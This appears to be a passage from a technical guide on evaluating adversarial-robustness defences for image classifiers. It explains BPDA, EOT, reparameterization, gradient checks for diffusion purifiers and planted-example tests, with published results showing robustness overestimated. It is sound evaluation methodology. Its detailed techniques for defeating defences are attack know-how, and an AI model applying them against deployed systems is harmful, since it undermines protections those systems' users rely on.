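An attack on a single defence may need several repairs. The 2018 input-transformation defence included five ways to alter an image before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against random cropping and rescaling, which is differentiable, and BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. They needed EOT and BPDA together against image quilting and against a method that drops random pixels and fills them in again.

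### Replacing a missing derivative: BPDA

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, runs the defence exactly as it is but uses a substitute when computing gradients. The simplest version applies when a defence cleans up an image with a function $g$ and then classifies it with a network $f$. A cleaned image usually looks much like the original, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attack treats the derivative of $g$ as that of the identity function:

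$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})} .$$

The attack cleans the current image $\hat{x}$, computes the network's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies the resulting step to $\hat{x}$.

Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1, and one pixel is at 0.52 with a budget of 0.031. The pixel rounds to 0.5, and the true derivative is 0. If the network's loss at 0.5 rises with the pixel's value, BPDA moves the pixel up. The first few steps of 0.01 don't change the rounded value, but after four steps the pixel reaches its limit of 0.551, and the network receives 0.6 instead of 0.5. The attack works because it accumulates small steps even while they have no visible effect.

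The general method can replace any layer $f^i$ inside a network:

1. Find a differentiable function $g$ with $g(x) \approx f^i(x)$.
2. Run the network forwards with the real layer $f^i$.
3. Run backpropagation with the derivative of $g$ in place of the derivative of $f^i$.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step and repeat.

BPDA's steps are approximate, so it often needs more of them than ordinary gradient descent. The evaluator must keep the real layer in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work against PixelDefend.

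BPDA works well only when its approximation is close to the component it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how several image-cleaning defences change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change them, which is consistent with BPDA's success against these defences. Diffusion-based defences make larger, structured changes, so the identity function approximates them poorly and BPDA is much less effective. If BPDA fails against a component that changes images a lot, the evaluator should look for a closer approximation before treating the failure as evidence of robustness.

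### Thermometer encoding from start to finish

The strongest version of thermometer encoding was trained on adversarial examples from seven steps of LS-PGA, a version of PGD that the defence's inventors made for encoded values. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, it kept 80% accuracy against LS-PGA but only 67% against examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

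The gap suggested that LS-PGA was failing, and the encoding's jumps between 0 and 1 were an obvious possible cause. For a pixel value $x$ and $l$ levels, digit $k$ is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Athalye and colleagues replaced this jump with a ramp when computing gradients:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big).$$

Rounding each entry of the ramp up to a whole number gives back the exact code. (They write that rounding down does this, but rounding down would turn every digit into 0.) With ten levels, a pixel at 0.68 has the code 1111110000. The ramp has a slope of 1 for the six thresholds below 0.68 and a slope of 0 for the others, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the loss derivatives for the first six digits. This is a crude guide. Within a budget of 0.031, the attack can only change the seventh digit,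 whose derivative is not part of the sum. The attack nevertheless worked well:

| Attack on the adversarially trained, encoded model | Accuracy left | Overestimate by LS-PGA, at least |
|---|---|---|
| LS-PGA | 80% | |
| Transfer from another model | 67% | 13 points |
| BPDA | 30% | 50 points |

The transfer attack showed that the 80% figure was too high, but it exposed only about a quarter of the overestimate that BPDA found. An evaluator who replaced 80% with 67% would still have reported more than twice the 30% accuracy that remained under BPDA. That 30% is also an upper bound, so the true overestimate may be larger than 50 points.

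BPDA also changed the conclusion about the defence. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so 67% would have suggested that the encoding helped, while 30% suggests that it did harm. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples, which were generated with LS-PGA, an attack too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

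### Averaging over random choices: EOT

Expectation over transformation, or EOT, attacks the average behaviour of a randomised defence. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ from a distribution $T$, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, L\big(f(t(x)), y\big) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x L\big(f(t(x)), y\big) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big).$$

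At each PGD step, the attack draws $k$ new random choices, computes a gradient for each and follows the average gradient. Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. A single gradient has the correct sign for that entry about 69% of the time, and an average of ten does about 94% of the time. To choose $k$, the evaluator can compute the average twice with different random choices and increase $k$ until the two results agree on most signs.

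Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning using EOT with $k = 10$ and reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Their attack also took many steps instead of one and corrected the exploding gradients, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from EOT.

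EOT does not help when the derivative is zero for every random choice, so attacks on random defences that also replace or round pixels need BPDA as well.

### Reparameterization and an incomplete repair

Some defences run an optimisation loop on each input before classifying it. Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the loop $g$ by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. The evaluator looks for a differentiable function $h$ with

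$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

and writes the attacked image as $x' = h(z)$. The defended model's output is then $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, so the attack can follow gradients with respect to $z$ without ever differentiating $g$. It still has to keep $h(z)$ within the perturbation budget.

Defense-GAN was a natural target for this method. To classify an image $x$, it searches for the list of numbers $z$ from which its generator $G$ produces the image closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$. Its inventors attacked it by differentiating through the whole search. Even with no limit on how much it could change the image, the attack caused errors on only 30% of images for the weakest model and under 5% for the strongest. An attack without a limit should always succeed, so Athalye and colleagues concluded that the gradients through the search were broken.

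They set $h = G$ and solved

$$\min_z\ \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes the desired error and $c$ sets its importance relative to the size of the change. Each step differentiates through the generator only once. After 50,000 steps, which took under a minute per image, the attack had succeeded on every image. The average change was about 1.4 times as large as the change needed to fool the undefended classifier.

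Because Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect, the condition $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ often fails for these examples. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the actual search with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. This figure is an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the defence as built, whereas the 0% result applies to an idealised version. It remains unclear how much of the 55% is real robustness and how much comes from gradients that BPDA repaired only partly.

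Gradients can also mislead when a defence compares an input with its nearest neighbours. Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure used to detect adversarial examples, depends on the distances from an input to its closest neighbours. The gradient describes the distances to the current neighbours, but a successful attack may need a different set. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring the detector and making examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

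### Wrongly computed gradients in diffusion-based purification

A model can have useful gradients that the evaluator's code computes wrongly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports this problem in attacks on diffusion-based purification. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this type, usually takes 100 small steps to remove the noise it has added to a CIFAR-10 image.

Ordinary backpropagation through all these steps needs too much memory, so DiffPure's inventors approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that choice and re-tested such defences, and *ADBM* (2024) called the adjoint method a flawed attack. The main alternative is checkpointing, which saves only the image after each step, then recalculates one step at a time during the backward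 pass. This takes longer but should give exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used checkpointing and found that DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, were less robust than their inventors had claimed.

Kassis and colleagues found faults in the checkpointed attacks as well:

- Rounding of the time steps. A widely used software library stores the time in a different number format from the one the checkpointing code may use. The recalculated steps then take place at slightly different times. On one CIFAR-10 image at DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.
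- Missing paths. GDMP compares the image with the original input at every step, so the input affects the result through many routes. Earlier attacks followed only some of them. The comparison is itself a gradient, and differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not compute by default.
- Mismatched steps. The code of Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, ran the purifier with one step size and computed gradients as if it had used another.
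- Too few random choices. Earlier attacks usually averaged 10 to 20 gradients per step, but the noise kept falling until about 64.

Kassis and colleagues checked their own code by confirming that every recalculated image exactly matched the one from the forward pass. Any evaluator who uses checkpointing can run the same check. For some earlier attacks, Kassis and colleagues inferred the rounding fault from the library those attacks had probably used.

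The corrected gradients lowered accuracy in most comparisons. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. In the top three rows, the attack succeeds if the model mislabels one purified copy of the final image, while in the bottom two it succeeds if the model mislabels any of ten copies.

| Defence | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy left | With corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
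| DiffPure | Checkpointing (2024) | 62.1% | 48.1% |
| DiffPure | Approximation with fewer steps (2023) | 48.3% | 48.1% |
| GDMP | Approximation with fewer steps (2023) | 24.5% | 19.5% |
| DiffPure, any of ten | Checkpointing, *DiffHammer* | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| GDMP, any of ten | Checkpointing, *DiffHammer* | 31.1% | 7.0% |

The second row limits what can be concluded about the correction, because a deliberately approximate method had already done as well on DiffPure. When Kassis and colleagues compared the two by majority vote over ten purified copies, the approximation left 43.8% accuracy and the exact gradients left 39.5%. They used 256 images and gave no error bars. In the *DiffHammer* rows, the attack algorithm also changed, from PGD in the earlier runs to AutoAttack in the new ones. Drops of 20 points or more are still too large to be sampling error.

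The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance path has no meaningful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% accuracy on one classifier. With corrected gradients, accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote over 128 copies, and to 2.7% when a single misclassified copy counted as a success for the attacker. The 25.8% figure is the better measure of the gradient repair, because the 2.7% also reflects a much more lenient rule for the attacker.

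Kassis and colleagues found these faults by reading code and comparing gradients, without a query attack. Query attacks on such a slow defence take a long time. Purifying 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image took them 26.5 seconds on one GPU, so 10,000 queries for each of 256 images would take about six days, even without repeating queries to average out the randomness. Their results also contain a warning sign that takes less computation to find. BPDA, which skips the purifier's gradients, left 32.8% accuracy on DiffPure under the any-of-ten rule, while the supposedly exact gradients in *DiffHammer* had left 36.9%. If a crude approximation does as well as an exact gradient, the evaluator should check the code for the exact one.

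Researchers disagree about why the earlier attacks failed. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failures to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness, and added a loss on the purifier's intermediate images. Wang and colleagues argued that averaging gradients over all random choices misleads the attack, so their attack, *DiffHammer*, concentrated on the choices that were easiest to exploit. Kassis and colleagues ran both methods with corrected gradients and concluded that neither addition was needed. Under majority voting on DiffPure, the standard attack and *DiffAttack* each left 39.5% accuracy, and *DiffHammer* left 38.3%. On GDMP, *DiffHammer* was clearly weaker than the standard attack, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with the standard attack's 16.8%.

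In one test, however, *DiffHammer* did better than the standard attack, reducing DiffPure's accuracy under the any-of-ten rule to 10.2% rather than 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, but this one amounts to 18 of the 256 images, more than chance would usually produce. Concentrating on vulnerable choices may therefore help when the attacker needs only one error.

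In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found that faulty gradients can also make purifiers that optimise each image in an inner loop look much more robust than they are. This happens when an attack doesn't differentiate through the loop properly, including its higher-order gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas also propose a purifier of this type and report that it improves on earlier ones under adaptive attacks.

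### When to stop repairing the attack

After each repair, the evaluator runs the repaired gradient attack on all the test images from its normal starting points and fills in the paired table again. The evaluator can stop making repairs when the gradient attack is at least as strong as the query attack on nearly every image, and the query attack alone succeeds on no more images than a second gradient run would add.

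In the suspect case from the paired tables, 150 of 1,000 images were query-only successes. Suppose more steps and a logit-based loss reduce that number only to 140, so the attack's settings were not the main problem. Switching off a rounding layer closes the gap between the two attacks, so the evaluator applies BPDA to that layer. The gradient attack now breaks 420 images instead of 200, and 9 query-only successes remain. That number is no longer surprising, because a second run of the gradient attack from new starting points breaks 8 images that the first run missed. Together, the 420 images and the 9 query-only successes put robust accuracy at 57.1% at most, compared with 65% before the repair. Any of the 8 images that are not among the 9 lower it further.

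If no repair brings the gradient attack level with the query attack, the evaluator should report accuracy as the share of inputs the model classifies correctly under every attack, including earlier versions of the gradient attack. The report should also give the number of inputs on which only the query attack succeeded and list the repairs that failed. Readers will then know that the gradient attack never worked properly on this model and that the stated accuracy may be much too high.

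## Further tests for when the query attack does not win

When a query attack does worse than a gradient attack, the model's gradients may be sound, or the same problem may have hindered both attacks. The comparison cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 5%, but masked gradients leave it with 60% accuracy under PGD. If a query attack leaves it with 65%, the comparison shows no sign of masking, although both figures are far too high.

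### Problems that defeat both attacks

Random choices at test time hinder both attacks, and a query attack needs far more averaging to overcome them. Rounded scores can also defeat both, because the gradient through the rounding is zero and a score-based attack cannot detect small improvements. Only a decision-based attack is unaffected by the rounding. Other defences distort their scores on purpose. Pintor and colleagues attacked a classifier that combined JPEG compression with a "reverse sigmoid" layer, which other researchers had designed to mislead anyone trying to copy a model by querying it. The layer also made the gradients misleading. Accuracy was at least 51% on adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network, but 1% under PGD with smooth substitutes for both components. Pintor and colleagues ran no query attack on this model, but a score-based one would have received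 the same distorted scores.

Both attacks can also fail because they run for too few steps or queries. A small perturbation budget makes the comparison less informative, because few images have adversarial examples for either attack to find. Repeating both attacks at a larger budget makes any difference between them more likely to appear.

Sometimes researchers do not run the query attack on the defended model. The defence in *DRIFT* passes each image through one of four small trained filters, chosen at random, before classifying it. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 80.5% without an attack and 77.3% under Square Attack. The Square Attack test assumes the attacker does not know about the filters, so its result is weak evidence about the gradients of the full defence. When the attacker averaged PGD's gradients over 20 random choices of filter, accuracy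 was 38.6%.

### The counterexample of Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, proposed a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values each time it runs:

$$\tilde{v}_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $v_i$ is one weight or internal value, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values in its layer, and $\alpha$ is a noise level that the network learns. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the noise is typically a tenth as large as the spread of the values. Ordinary training reduced $\alpha$ to almost zero, so Rakin and colleagues used adversarial training and kept the noise on while PGD generated the training examples.

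Rakin and colleagues reported that a small network with noisy weights kept 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255, 6.8 points better than adversarial training without noise. They criticised earlier random defences for relying on obfuscated gradients. Their own tests included transfer attacks and ZOO, a score-based query attack.

The defence became a counterexample to a common way of ruling out masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs, one of which is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. Researchers began to treat the list as a checklist and to claim real robustness if a defence showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, re-tested noise injection on ResNet-50 networks that they had adversarially trained on 100 ImageNet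 classes. They ran ten steps of PGD from five random starts, first with one noisy gradient per step and then with the average of 25 (EOT). These are some of the results at a budget of 4/255:

| Network | No attack | One gradient step | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Noisy weights, one noise level per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
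| Noisy weights, one noise level per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noisy layer outputs, one noise level per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the network in the second row seemed to gain 9.7 points from the noise. With EOT, it was 6.4 points worse than the plain network. The plain network makes no random choices, so EOT has nothing to average there. All five noisy versions of ResNet-50 that Popovic and colleagues tested fell below the plain network under EOT, at budgets of both 2/255 and 4/255. The same reversal occurred on a vision transformer, but the differences were smaller.

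Popovic and colleagues did not run the five checks on their own networks. They relied on the original paper's report that the defence passed, which was based on different networks and images. Their own results confirm only that PGD was stronger than a single gradient step. The original query attack, ZOO, is also a weak choice because it estimates slopes from small differences in scores, which the injected noise disturbs. The counterexample therefore shows that a defence can pass the checklist as researchers usually apply it even when its apparent gain comes from masked gradients, but not that a long, carefully averaged query attack would have missed the problem. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but caution that even this may not catch every case.

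### The other four warning signs

One warning sign of masked gradients is a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it fools the model on fewer images, Athalye and colleagues suspect that it is stuck at a local optimum. Poor attack settings can produce the same result. With a budget of 8 grey levels, ten PGD steps of half a level move a pixel by at most 5 levels, while a one-step attack uses all 8. The sign can be absent even when gradients are masked. On the Inception v3 network trained against single-step attacks, two gradient steps caused more errors than one, although the gradients at the original images were worse than random directions.

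An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. If it fails on any image, its search is flawed. Pintor and colleagues ran this check with APGD on six published robust classifiers, using ten images for each. The attack failed on at least two images for every classifier and on all ten for one. They concluded that all six robustness evaluations were unreliable.

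That conclusion may be too strong. An unlimited attack can get stuck far from the original image, in a region that a search limited to 8/255 would never enter. APGD's step size may also contribute. It starts at twice the budget, so if the budget covers the full pixel range, the first step sends almost every pixel to one end of that range. An evaluator whose unlimited attack fails should repeat it with smaller steps. If the attack succeeds, that does not show that the gradients are useful close to the original image, since large steps can carry the attack past a region where they are not.

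Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the perturbation budget. On a randomised model, this test can give a false positive. If the model mislabels an unaltered image once in 10,000 attempts, 100,000 samples will produce about ten errors unrelated to the changes to the image, so the evaluator has to recheck each one several times.

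Random sampling is a weak search even on a linear model. If the model has 3,072 input values and weights of equal size, a typical random pattern of shifts changes the loss by about 1/55 as much as shifting every value in its best direction. The best of 100,000 random patterns achieves only about 8% of the possible increase.

A larger perturbation budget should increase an attack's success, because it includes every change that the smaller budget allowed. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a clear violation of this in defences that compress and decompress an image before classifying it. With a learned compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy under 400 steps of PGD fell only from 79.1% at a budget of 2/255 to 77.8% at 16/255. Such a small drop can also be a false alarm if the evaluator raises the budget without raising the step size or the number of steps.

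Accuracy that falls as the budget grows is weak evidence of sound gradients. *DRIFT* reports these accuracies for its defence on ViT-B/16, with PGD averaging 5, 10 or 20 gradients per step:

| Budget | 5 gradients | 10 gradients | 20 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

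Accuracy falls steadily in every column, so none of the three attacks shows the warning sign. Yet the attack with five gradients, the number used in the main tests in *DRIFT*, overestimates robust accuracy by at least 19 points at the two larger budgets. Accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 gradients, so even the figures in the last column may be too high.

### Comparing the gradient with measured slopes

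A more direct test is to check whether the gradient correctly predicts how the loss changes. The evaluator picks a direction $v$ of length 1 and a distance $\eta$, and compares the slope predicted by the gradient with the slope measured from two queries:

$$\Delta = \left|\ v \cdot \nabla_x L(x)\ -\ \frac{L(x + \eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta}\ \right| .$$

*DRIFT* applied this test to ViT-B/16 with its filters switched on, using ten random directions per image and three distances. The code averaged over the random filters and used the same filters for both ends of each probe. This prevents a difference between filters from looking like a slope. In the backward pass it treated the filters as if they left the image unchanged. The gradients had a median length of 1.67, and the mismatches were as follows:

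| Distance $\eta$ | Median mismatch | Mean mismatch | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0056 | 0.0118 | 0.0263 |
| 0.001 | 0.0077 | 0.0123 | 0.0251 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0048 | 0.0157 | 0.0411 |

*DRIFT* presents these mismatches as small and concludes that the gradients are informative, but the slopes are just as small. A random direction in a space with $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the predicted slope is typically the gradient's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.0043. The median mismatch is larger than this at all three distances. If the measured slopes are also around 0.004, an all-zero gradient would have done about as well on this test.

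The mismatch does not prove that the gradients are masked either. Ignoring the filters in the backward pass makes the gradient approximate. Rounding also matters at the shortest distance, because the loss at the two ends of a probe differs by only about 0.000001, close to the precision of 32-bit arithmetic.

A few changes make the test more useful:

- Measure along the gradient's own direction. The predicted slope is then the full length of the gradient, 1.67 in this case, so a mismatch of 0.005 really would be small.
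- Report the measured slope divided by the predicted one. A ratio near 1 means close agreement, whatever the scale of the loss.
- Include distances as long as the attack's steps. PGD in *DRIFT* moved each pixel by 0.4/255 per step, a total length of about 0.61, which is 60 times the longest probe.

Suppose the ratio is 1.0 at a distance of 0.001 but 0.05 at a distance of 0.6. Then the code computes the derivative correctly, but it describes the loss over too short a distance for PGD to use. Averaging gradients over nearby points may help. If the ratio is already far from 1 at short distances, and rounding is not the reason, the gradient is wrong or the loss is extremely jagged. Ordinary curvature also lowers the ratio at long distances, so the evaluator should measure the ratio on a similar model without the defence for comparison.

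Distance matters for plots of the loss too. *DRIFT* shows a smooth surface around an image and presents it as further evidence against masking. The plot extends 3/255 in each of two random directions. If these directions have length 1, as the description implies, a typical pixel value changes by less than a hundredth of one grey level along either axis. A defence that rounded every pixel to the nearest whole grey level could look smooth on that scale.

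### Replacing the gradient with random noise

If a gradient is useful, an attack that follows it should do better than one that follows noise. To test this, the evaluator runs PGD twice with the same starting points, step size and number of steps, and replaces the gradient with a random vector in the second run.

Räber and colleagues tested Hyperprior, whose accuracy had barely changed as the budget grew, by replacing the gradient through the compression model with noise. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with 400 steps each. At a budget of 4/255, PGD left 78.92% accuracy with the real gradient and 79.22% with noise. At 16/255, it left 77.84% with the real gradient and 76.58% with noise, so noise was slightly more effective. The gradient through Hyperprior therefore gave the attack almost no advantage over noise.

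They then looked for a better gradient. One attack treated compression as if it left the image unchanged. Another trained a separate network, a U-Net, to imitate the compression model and used its gradient in the backward pass. These results are for ten PGD steps at 4/255:

| Attack on a ResNet-50 with Hyperprior | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.7% |
| PGD through the compression model | 78.8% |
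| PGD on the classifier alone, transferred | 48.8% |
| BPDA, compression treated as leaving the image unchanged | 10.9% |
| BPDA, with the U-Net's gradient | 1.0% |

The noise test takes only one extra run and needs no approximation of the defence. It detects gradients that are completely useless, but poor gradients can still beat noise. Ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of one noise-injection network from 82.0% to 60.6%, so its gradients contained some information, yet EOT found many more errors. The test also cannot help if both versions of the attack succeed on every image, or if the model is so robust that both fail on every image.

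Räber and colleagues reported the noise test only for Hyperprior. They argue that another compression model, CRDR, is genuinely more robust when set to produce realistic images, partly because attacks that used its own gradients usually did at least as well as attacks that used a substitute. However, they ran most of these comparisons with only 10 steps. On a sample of 5,000 images at 4/255, this version of CRDR had 36.1% accuracy after 10 steps, 19.9% after 200 and 19.2% after 400. The longest attack may therefore be close to converging, but a better gradient might still lower the accuracy. Räber and colleagues also found that this version's loss surface was about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's, and they acknowledged some masking.

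### Planting adversarial examples

Tests of the gradient leave open whether the attack as a whole could find adversarial examples if they existed. Zimmermann and colleagues answer this by altering the defended model so that every tested image has at least one. An attack that misses the planted examples is too weak to support a claim of robustness. For each image, their test works as follows:

1. Draw one random point at a corner of the perturbation budget, where every pixel has changed by the full $\epsilon$. This is the planted example. Draw 999 other points slightly further inside the budget.
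2. Run all the points, and the original image, through every layer of the defended model except the last.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the planted example and one for everything else. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover a similar range to the original model's. Otherwise the change of scale could make the attack easier or harder.
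5. Attack the new model with exactly the attack from the original evaluation, and record whether it finds any input in the planted example's class.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 95%. The test leaves the defence's earlier layers unchanged, so most features that hinder the attack on the original model also hinder it in the test.

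The test must be set at the right difficulty. Adding inside points or moving the decision boundary closer to the planted example makes it harder. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If no version allows this, the attack fails the test. To pass, it must also do clearly better than random sampling. For one defence, ordinary PGD and AutoPGD found fewer planted examples as the test became harder, while FAB, another white-box attack, still found all of them. FAB was also the strongest attack on the original model, leaving 0.7% accuracy compared with 32.3% for PGD and 8.2% for AutoPGD.

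They applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. It flagged the original evaluation of 11. Nobody had previously broken two of these:

- One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but its evaluation scored only 4%. The code had left batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, in its training mode, so the model changed during the attack. Correcting this and increasing PGD from 20 to 75 steps raised the score to 100% and reduced robust accuracy to 1% or less.
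- The other defence tried to detect adversarial examples and had a reported accuracy of 99%. Its original attack had ignored the detector. An attack that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary image scored 99% and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

Defences with a detector need two versions of the test. In one, the planted example must escape the detector. In the other, the evaluator reverses the detector's decision, so the attack must find an example the detector would normally reject. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

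The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, random sampling succeeded too often for the result to be informative. In the other, the attack moved images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot reveal this error because its two-class model labels every original image correctly.

All 13 defences turned out to be much weaker than claimed, so the 11 detections show how often the test catches bad evaluations, not how often it rejects good ones. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also scored below 95%. A failing score therefore means the attack can probably be improved, even if it has already found many errors.

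The test works with any kind of attack, so an evaluator can also use it to judge a query attack that lost. If the query attack cannot find planted examples, its failure on the original model is weak evidence about the gradients. The planted examples should not be too rare, though, or even a query attack that works well on the original model may run out of queries before finding one.

### Indicators of attack failure

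Pintor and colleagues developed six automatic checks that look for known problems in the gradient attack itself:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the code cannot compute it | BPDA, or a loss based on the logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more at points very close to the image | EOT, or averaging over nearby points |
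| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a point that is not one | Save the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a substitute model but not the full defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
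| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the change | A different loss |

For unstable predictions, the code draws $s = 100$ random points near the image and calculates

$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at the $i$-th point. If the loss is 0.5 at the image and differs by 0.2 on average nearby, $V$ is 0.4. The measured average was 0.41 for k-WTA and 1.0 for a defence that randomly transforms its inputs, compared with about 0.03 or less for the other models. Dividing by $L_0$ can cause false alarms when the model is very confident. With a loss of 0.001, a change of only 0.0002 gives a $V$ of 0.2.

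Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences whose original evaluations were wrong, and each evaluation triggered at least one indicator. The suggested repairs reduced the defences' accuracy from 32–95% to 9% or less. Two sound evaluations, of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, triggered none. However, Pintor and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same models and attacked only 100 images per model, so the indicators may separate good and bad evaluations less cleanly on new defences.

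The original attack on k-WTA triggered four of the indicators. Averaging gradients, saving the best point and running more steps reduced accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still fired after these changes, which suggested that the attack could be stronger. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced k-WTA's accuracy to almost 0% with more averaging.

No single indicator is enough. Defensive distillation makes the loss so flat that both its variation near the image and its improvement in the last steps are exactly 0. The indicators for unstable predictions and incomplete optimisation therefore do not detect the problem, and neither does FOSC when the gradient is zero. Only the checks for unavailable gradients and unconstrained failure detect it.

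Pintor and colleagues recommend checking for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images before running the full attack, because either problem would make the attack a waste of time. After the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fixes any problems, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the ordinary attack still fails for no apparent reason, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack.

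Even if no indicator shows masked gradients, a stronger attack may still succeed. Suppose a defence turns the loss into wide steps, each sloping gently in a misleading direction. The gradient is not zero, the loss hardly varies near the image, and PGD can settle at the edge of the perturbation budget without causing a misclassification. The evaluator could detect this by measuring slopes over longer distances, or by planting adversarial examples and checking whether the attack finds them.

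## Text, tables and other inputs that cannot change smoothly

When an attacker has to swap whole words or keep a loan application valid, a query attack can outperform a gradient attack even though the model's gradients are correct. Such a result is therefore weaker evidence of masked gradients on text or tables than on images.

An attacker who substitutes words has a limited set of choices, so the input changes in jumps. This differs from the masked gradients of a defence that rounds pixels, where the attacker can still change each pixel gradually and the model causes the missing slope. Carlini and colleagues consider audio the closest domain to images, because its inputs are mostly continuous, and language much less similar.

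### A word swap that the gradient ranks wrongly

A text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. If $M$ is the logit margin, which is positive when the model makes an error, the gradient gives this estimate of the effect of replacing word $w$ with word $s$:

$$M(e_s) - M(e_w) \approx (e_s - e_w)\cdot \nabla_{e_w} M .$$

*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) uses this kind of estimate to choose substitutions that lower a model's loss, aiming to make personal texts useless as training data. An attacker would instead choose substitutions that raise the loss or the margin.

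Suppose the embeddings have two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the margin is

$$M(a, b) = -0.5 + 2a - a^2 + 0.5b .$$

The original word is "good", at (0, 0), where the gradient is (2, 0.5). The attacker may replace it with "decent" or "fine".

| Word | Embedding | Estimated margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| decent | (2, 0) | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| fine | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

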